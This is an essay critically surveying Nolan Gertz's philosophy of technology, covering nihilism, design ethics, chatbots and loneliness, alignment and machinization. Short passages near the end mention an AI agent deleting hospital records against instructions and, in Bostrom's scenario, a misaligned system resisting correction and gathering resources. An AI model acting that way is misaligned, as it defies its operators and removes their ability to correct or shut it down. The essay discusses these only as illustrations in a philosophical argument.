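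John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Does Technology Induce Nihilism?* (2019), distinguishes two kinds of nihilism. Metaphysical nihilists believe there are no facts about what is good or obligatory, while practical nihilists behave as if nothing mattered. Danaher thinks Gertz writes about the practical kind while more or less taking the metaphysical kind for granted. He asks what grounds Gertz then has for preferring active nihilism to passive. If it's a mere preference, there is no reason to argue for it, and if it's more than that, some values are real.

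Gertz can escape the contradiction, because his definition of nihilism as evasion doesn't require him to deny that values exist. But he then has to admit that he is making a moral criticism of technology, although he presents the book as an inquiry into what people mean by "better" and "worse". Danaher would accept the criticism but finds it less novel, since Vallor and others have made similar ones.

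Danaher also doubts that retreating from reality is as bad as Gertz implies. Real things happen to people in virtual worlds, and a demanding video game might develop skills that watching television doesn't. Gertz has made this objection harder to answer by denying, in a passage that Poulos quotes, that there is a "real world" separate from the "cyber world". He can't then complain that a person watching Netflix has left the real world. He has to say that she is avoiding herself, which he can't know without knowing why she is watching.

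Poulos raises a different objection. Gertz follows Nietzsche in treating Christianity as a rejection of the body and of this world, but Poulos replies that a long Christian tradition, drawing on Aristotle, holds that soul and body belong together. This weakens Gertz's historical account more than his argument about Netflix, which could be made without any view of Christianity.

### Cause or interpretation?

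In these books, Gertz claims that people turn to their devices because they want to evade reality, and that the devices make them more evasive. He offers some evidence. According to Danaher, he gives statistics on how much time people spend watching video, and Miller mentions research on how people use Tinder. Such evidence can show what people do with a technology, but not whether a nurse who watches three episodes after a night shift is hiding from her freedom or is just tired.

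To support the claim that technology makes matters worse, he would need to compare people before and after they adopted a device, or similar people with and without it. He would also need a way to measure evasion beyond counting hours on the device. He told del Val that nihilism itself has changed less than the possibilities for it. As a boy he watched other people play video games by looking over their shoulders, and now children watch on YouTube. This claim is more modest and probably safer, but it leaves open whether anyone is more nihilistic as a result.

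The books are therefore best read as an interpretation. A reader may recognize her own evenings in it, and Gertz seems to want that more than survey evidence. But her recognition doesn't establish how common nihilism is or that technology caused it.

### From users to designers

In the Mare interview, Gertz said that people blame Mark Zuckerberg when "The problem is us, the users." That view leaves designers with very little to do, but *Beauvoir versus Behavior Change* (2024), which he wrote with Deger Ozkaramanli, addresses them directly. It starts from the dilemma that products designed to steer people's behaviour for the good of society also restrict their freedom, and seem necessary only because people won't give up some of that freedom voluntarily.

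Technocratic designers leave the decision to experts, while others prefer a more democratic process. Libertarian paternalists, who fall between the two, keep all the options open but arrange them so that most people choose the one that is good for them. An employer does this by enrolling all staff in a pension and letting them opt out. Gertz and Ozkaramanli object that all these approaches treat freedom as an obstacle to sustainability, public health or less crime. Following Beauvoir, they argue that freedom is the basis of all moral values, so designers cannot simply weigh it against the others.

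Gertz can therefore answer Danaher that he prefers active nihilism because people who examine their values are exercising the freedom on which, in Beauvoir's view, all values depend. This view also explains why he objects to rewarding recycling with points. Like the Fitbit, the scheme gives people a target to meet, and this target is based on someone else's idea of a good citizen.

A designer who accepted this might show residents where their rubbish goes and let them decide what to do. The residents might well recycle less than they did when they earned points, and Gertz and Ozkaramanli would have to accept that.

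## What does Gertz say about artificial intelligence?

Gertz is more worried that humans are becoming like machines than that machines are becoming like humans. He thinks many people welcome this change because a machine never has to decide how to live. He has developed this argument since 2023 in magazine essays, a new edition of *Nihilism and Technology* and an academic paper. In his earlier work he accused people of using technology to avoid boredom and small decisions, and he now accuses them of using it to avoid thinking.

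### Ellul and the pursuit of efficiency

Gertz begins *More than Machines* (2023), an essay for the Catholic magazine Commonweal, with two disputes about AI. Hollywood's screenwriters had voted to strike, partly because studios would not negotiate limits on using AI to write scripts. Teachers could no longer tell who had written their students' homework. Some teachers wanted to bring back oral exams, while others wanted students to prompt ChatGPT and edit the results. Gertz asks why fighting AI and embracing it seem to be the only options, and finds an answer in the work of Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and theologian.

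Ellul's central concept is technique, the search for the most efficient method in every human activity. Cooks and comedians have always had techniques, each suited to a particular purpose. Ellul feared that people were losing interest in the purposes and asking only how to do things with the least time and effort, until "good" meant just "efficient". A studio that thinks this way values a screenwriter for how quickly she turns out profitable scripts.

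In the Commonweal essay, Gertz applies this to thinking, feeling and creating. Someone who cares only about efficiency treats these activities as tasks, so all that matters about writing an essay is the finished essay, and a machine that produces one has done everything that matters. Gertz concludes that people who see thinking this way have already conceded that machines are their equals, however good the machines are. He imagines a student who sees a paper as a means to a degree, the degree as a means to a job and the job as a means to money, and for whom using ChatGPT is therefore the sensible choice.

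The argument moves too quickly from how people describe thinking to how they think. A student who wants a good grade can still become interested in the Thirty Years' War halfway through a paper on it. Efficiency also can't be anyone's only value, because a method is always efficient at achieving something else. Ellul answers that new tools supply the goals, since people decide a thing is worth doing once a machine can do it. That may be true of counting steps, but people wanted to cure tuberculosis long before they had the drugs to do it.

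Ellul also thought that technique undermines democracy. Politicians can't judge a technology without advice from technicians, most of whom don't want to govern. Gertz sees this in congressional hearings on the tech industry, where members of Congress show a poor grasp of the subject and rely on insiders and lobbyists. In Ellul's view, officials try to decide as a machine would, using information machines have gathered, and as a result neither voters nor experts are in charge.

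The philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg objected that Ellul neglected the human decisions behind technological progress. Gertz replies that Ellul was pessimistic precisely because he knew people were making these decisions. Ellul saw three ways out of the world of technique: a nuclear war, an act of God, or people realizing what they had made. He wrote hoping for the third. Gertz's reply shows that Ellul thought people could change course, but it doesn't explain what would lead people who judge everything by efficiency to question it. The writers' strike might support Gertz better than Ellul does on this point, because the writers refused a cheaper way of making scripts and won limits on the use of AI that autumn.

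### Aligning AI with whose values?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend, or in accordance with human values. Gertz objects that current human values produced AI. He would rather ask whether people can align their values with their humanity.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats "human values" as settled and wholesome. A perfectly obedient AI could help a studio fire its writers. But much alignment research addresses the narrower problem of whether a system will do what its operators want at all. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records after the staff told it not to, something has gone wrong, whatever one thinks of the hospital's values.

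Gertz's alternative also needs explaining. Existentialists usually doubt that there is a fixed human nature, so it isn't obvious what "our humanity" could be. He could follow Beauvoir and answer that it is freedom. Values that fit our humanity would then leave people room to decide what to become. On that reading, he could support alignment research that keeps people able to correct and refuse AI systems.

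### Talking to a brick wall

In *ChatGPT: the route to loneliness?* (2023), Gertz considers companies that market chatbots as a remedy for loneliness. One of his two explanations of why someone would want to talk to a machine is that the person prefers a monologue and wants someone to talk *at*. He compares this to playing catch with a brick wall. The ball comes back, but the wall didn't throw it, and a player who doesn't understand geometry may find the ball's path more surprising than it is.

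The other, more hopeful explanation is that a chatbot feels no embarrassment and doesn't hold back out of politeness, and the user may feel less shame too, as people do when they confide in a baby or a cat. Talking to a chatbot could therefore take people outside their own experience at least as well as a human conversation does. Gertz takes this possibility seriously, though the essay as a whole warns that even the hopeful story about chatbots could lead to danger.

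The brick wall describes ELIZA well, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. It describes current chatbots less well, since they can tell a user about a medicine he has never heard of or find a flaw in his plan. Gertz would do better to argue that the exchange lacks a friend who has troubles of her own and might leave if the user never asks about them.

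In March 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published two related studies of whether chatbots make people lonelier. In one of them, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence and less socializing. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

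In the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang and colleagues used software to look for emotional cues in over three million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. Gertz's worry may therefore apply to only a minority of ChatGPT's users, though that would still be a great many people.

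These results are compatible with his worry but don't confirm it. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the kind of conversation, so they could test its effects, but participants largely chose how much to use the chatbot. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, and it relied on participants' self-reports over a single month. To test Gertz's claim, researchers would have to compare, over a much longer period, lonely people who get a chatbot with similar people who don't.

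### The revolt against responsibility

In November 2023, Gertz reviewed Adam Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity* for Commonweal. Kirsch describes two groups who think that humanity's reign on Earth is ending and that people should welcome this. Antihumanists see climate change as proof that humans are destroyers. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, perhaps by replacing humans with a better species. Gertz thinks both groups are engaged in a "revolt against responsibility".

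Gertz argues that antihumanists blame everyone for what particular corporations and governments have done, which he says leaves no one responsible. A woman who takes the bus to work and an oil company are both part of humanity, but they are not equally to blame. He prefers to call the present age the Capitalocene, a name Jason W. Moore and Donna Haraway have used to put the blame on capitalism.

This is hard to reconcile with some of his other work. He told Mare that the problem with Facebook was its users. In the Ellul essay he traces AI to "human values", although a small number of companies and investors decided to build it. By the standard of his Kirsch review, he should say whose values he means.

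Gertz accuses transhumanists of assuming, without support, that past technological progress will continue and that a posthuman successor would save people rather than replace them. To be saved, people would have to move their minds onto new hardware like software. Gertz considers this idea a crude form of mind-body dualism, and says that even Descartes didn't think mind and body could actually be separated.

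Gertz is wrong about Descartes, who denied that the mind sits in the body like a sailor in a ship but did argue that it could exist without the body. The charge of dualism also doesn't apply to many transhumanists, who think the mind is a pattern of physical activity that would always need something physical to run on. Gertz has a stronger point when he says nobody has explained how a physical system can be conscious. Until somebody does, a person who pays to have her mind uploaded can't know whether the upload will be conscious.

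In his most political argument, Gertz says that digital immortality attracts ageing billionaires and that only the richest could afford it if it worked. He adds that virtual beings would depend on data centres, which use huge amounts of electricity. The companies that helped cause the climate crisis can then present more technology as the solution, much as Nietzsche's ascetic priests offered cures for the diseases they spread.

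### Does AI exist?

The second edition of *Nihilism and Technology* (2024) has a new final chapter, "The AI Christ". According to the description in the University of Twente's announcement of a talk Gertz gave in Cambridge, the edition explains "why AI doesn't exist, why ChatGPT shouldn't exist" and criticizes people who look to superhuman beings to save them from climate change. The chapter title fits this criticism because it presents AI as a saviour, much as the first edition described Google as having taken over some of God's work.

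"AI doesn't exist" could mean that the term doesn't refer to any single technology. Bender (2026), a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, points out that the term covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend products and generate text. This is a fair warning against talking about what "AI" can do, but a loose category can still contain real things, just as medicine includes both surgery and vaccination.

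The phrase could also mean that these systems aren't intelligent. In the Ellul essay, Gertz described ChatGPT's academic papers as words strung together according to statistical probabilities. That describes how the system produces text but doesn't settle how good the text is. If a chatbot writes a mathematical proof and a separate program checks every step, the proof is correct however the chatbot arrived at it. Gertz could still deny that the chatbot understood the proof, but he couldn't say that it merely looks like one.

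Gertz's claim that ChatGPT shouldn't exist doesn't depend on any of this. It resembles his outright rejection of drones. In his essays, he gives reasons to regret some uses of ChatGPT, such as a student using it for a paper and perhaps a lonely person confessing to it. But he doesn't weigh these against uses like that of an immigrant answering a letter from her landlord. A case against the product as a whole would need that comparison.

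### Cukier's optimism

In *The day the AI dream died* (2024), Gertz recalls a festival debate with Kenneth Cukier, an editor at *The Economist*. The debate may have been recorded as *Do we need technological progress?*, a Philosophy for Our Times podcast episode in which the two men and the historian Caitjan Gainty disagree about progress. Cukier called Gertz's view of technology needlessly pessimistic. He granted that technology had caused many of the world's problems, but expected it to help solve them too, including climate change. He admitted that he might be "Panglossian", after the Voltaire character who thinks everything is for the best.

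Gertz says people may rely on AI less to solve problems than to escape them. He suspects that AI distracts people from global crises while making money for its owners.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Cukier is talking about what technology can do and Gertz about why people trust in it. Cukier is right that cutting emissions takes solar panels and heat pumps. A government that delays building wind farms because it expects a future AI to find something better is evading the problem in the sense Gertz means. But an engineer who uses AI to reduce waste in a power grid is not evading it, and Gertz needs a way to distinguish the two cases.

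The introduction to his essay also describes the hype around AI as starting to wear off. Some people may well have been disillusioned in 2024, but the technology kept improving quickly. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and later agents have done much better.

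These gains don't refute Gertz's argument about values. The index measures only whether the finished work is good enough, which is how Ellul said a society of technique would judge everything. When a machine does a job well, people are more tempted to see the job as nothing more than its result. By the same reasoning, AI's failures don't support the argument, so fading hype doesn't help Gertz. AI's successes do make his position harder to defend, because refusing a machine that helped find a cure for a disease would be much more difficult than refusing one that writes bad essays.

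### Machinization

Gertz's most developed academic statement on AI is *AI and the machinization of humans* (2026), which he wrote with Siri Beerends and Ciano Aydin for the journal *AI and Ethics*. Beerends is a cultural sociologist who did doctoral research at Twente on how people are becoming more machine-like, according to the PublicSpaces conference profile *Siri Beerends*. In an earlier paper, Beerends and Aydin argued that when people debate whether an AI's intelligence is authentic, they end up with a fixed idea of what a human being is, which leaves no room for humans to be indeterminate.

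Machinization is the process by which people come to think, create and decide like machines. The three authors give an example of each: computation replaces human thought, art and culture become subject to computation, and people passively follow statistics where they once made active decisions.

The example about decisions is the easiest to test and perhaps the least convincing. A doctor who follows a statistical rule when deciding which patients need a scan may save more lives than one who trusts her instincts, and choosing a good rule is itself a decision. The harm begins when she can no longer say why she follows the rule or when she would stop. In art, much depends on who uses the computer. A composer who throws away ninety generated melodies and rewrites the next one is still making choices, but a platform that commissions music based on its data may leave her few to make. People have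 also used tools for parts of their thinking since they began writing things down, so the argument needs evidence that AI takes over the judgment as well as the labour.

They place these changes in a longer history, drawing on Lewis Mumford and Joseph Weizenbaum. Mumford, an American historian of technology, thought the first great machine was the thousands of labourers whom the pharaohs organized to build the pyramids. He also thought the mechanical clock did more than the steam engine to create the industrial age, because it taught people to act in step. Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, was shocked when colleagues confided in his program, and he came to believe people had grown too much like machines.

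This history supports the authors' claim that machinization is older than AI, but it also makes it harder to say what AI adds. *Beyond humanism*, an article about people's relations with chatbots, criticizes Weizenbaum in particular. It treats his history as a moralistic fable about humans losing their autonomy to their tools, and points out that he could see his colleagues' enjoyment of ELIZA only as a delusion. Gertz risks the same mistake when he decides from the outside what people are doing with their chatbots.

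The paper's other explanation, which is existential, most clearly reflects Gertz's older work. *AI and the machinization of humans* uses Nietzsche, Sartre and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan to describe the burdens of being human. Sartre, for instance, thought that people often pretend to have no choice because freedom frightens them. Religion used to relieve this burden by telling people what a human being is and by making a higher power responsible for it. According to the paper, AI now seems to play a similar role, and using it to escape these burdens is undesirable.

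Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to leave his job. If he follows its advice and later blames it, he fits the description well. If the chatbot instead asks what he would regret, and he spends a week thinking about that, he has taken up the burden with some help. Religion can also work both ways, since many believers have found that faith gave them harder decisions.

### What about extinction?

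Some researchers fear that AI could kill everyone. In the version of this argument made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, developers build a system far more capable than people, but its goals aren't quite the ones they intended. The system then resists correction and gathers resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. In the Ellul essay, Gertz mentions that even tech CEOs worry about a threat to humanity, but concludes that technique is the far more fundamental threat.

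That doesn't answer the technical case, which depends on whether training can reliably give a system the intended goals and whether people could shut it down if training failed. Those are questions about how AI systems work, and a theory of what modern people value can't settle them. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) makes the Ellulian reply that machines are already out of control. But "out of control" there means that nobody steers technological development as a whole, while Bostrom worries about a particular system that its operators can't control. Both could be happening at once. If Ellul is right that efficiency overrides every other value, companies are also more likely to skimp on safety, which gives Gertz a reason to take Bostrom more seriously.

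Gertz has more in common with the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes an existential risk that requires no sudden revolt by machines. People could lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over more of what they do. In culture, for example, AI systems might produce ideas faster than anyone could understand them. An ideology that harms people has so far needed enough living people to sustain it, but AI systems could sustain one without people.

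The two accounts differ on whether machines will continue to need people. Gertz, following Ellul, says that humans became subordinate to machines for the mundane reason that machines break down and somebody has to look after them. This dependence is miserable, but it gives the people who do the repairs some power, since they can strike, as the screenwriters did. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a danger that comes from machines no longer needing people.
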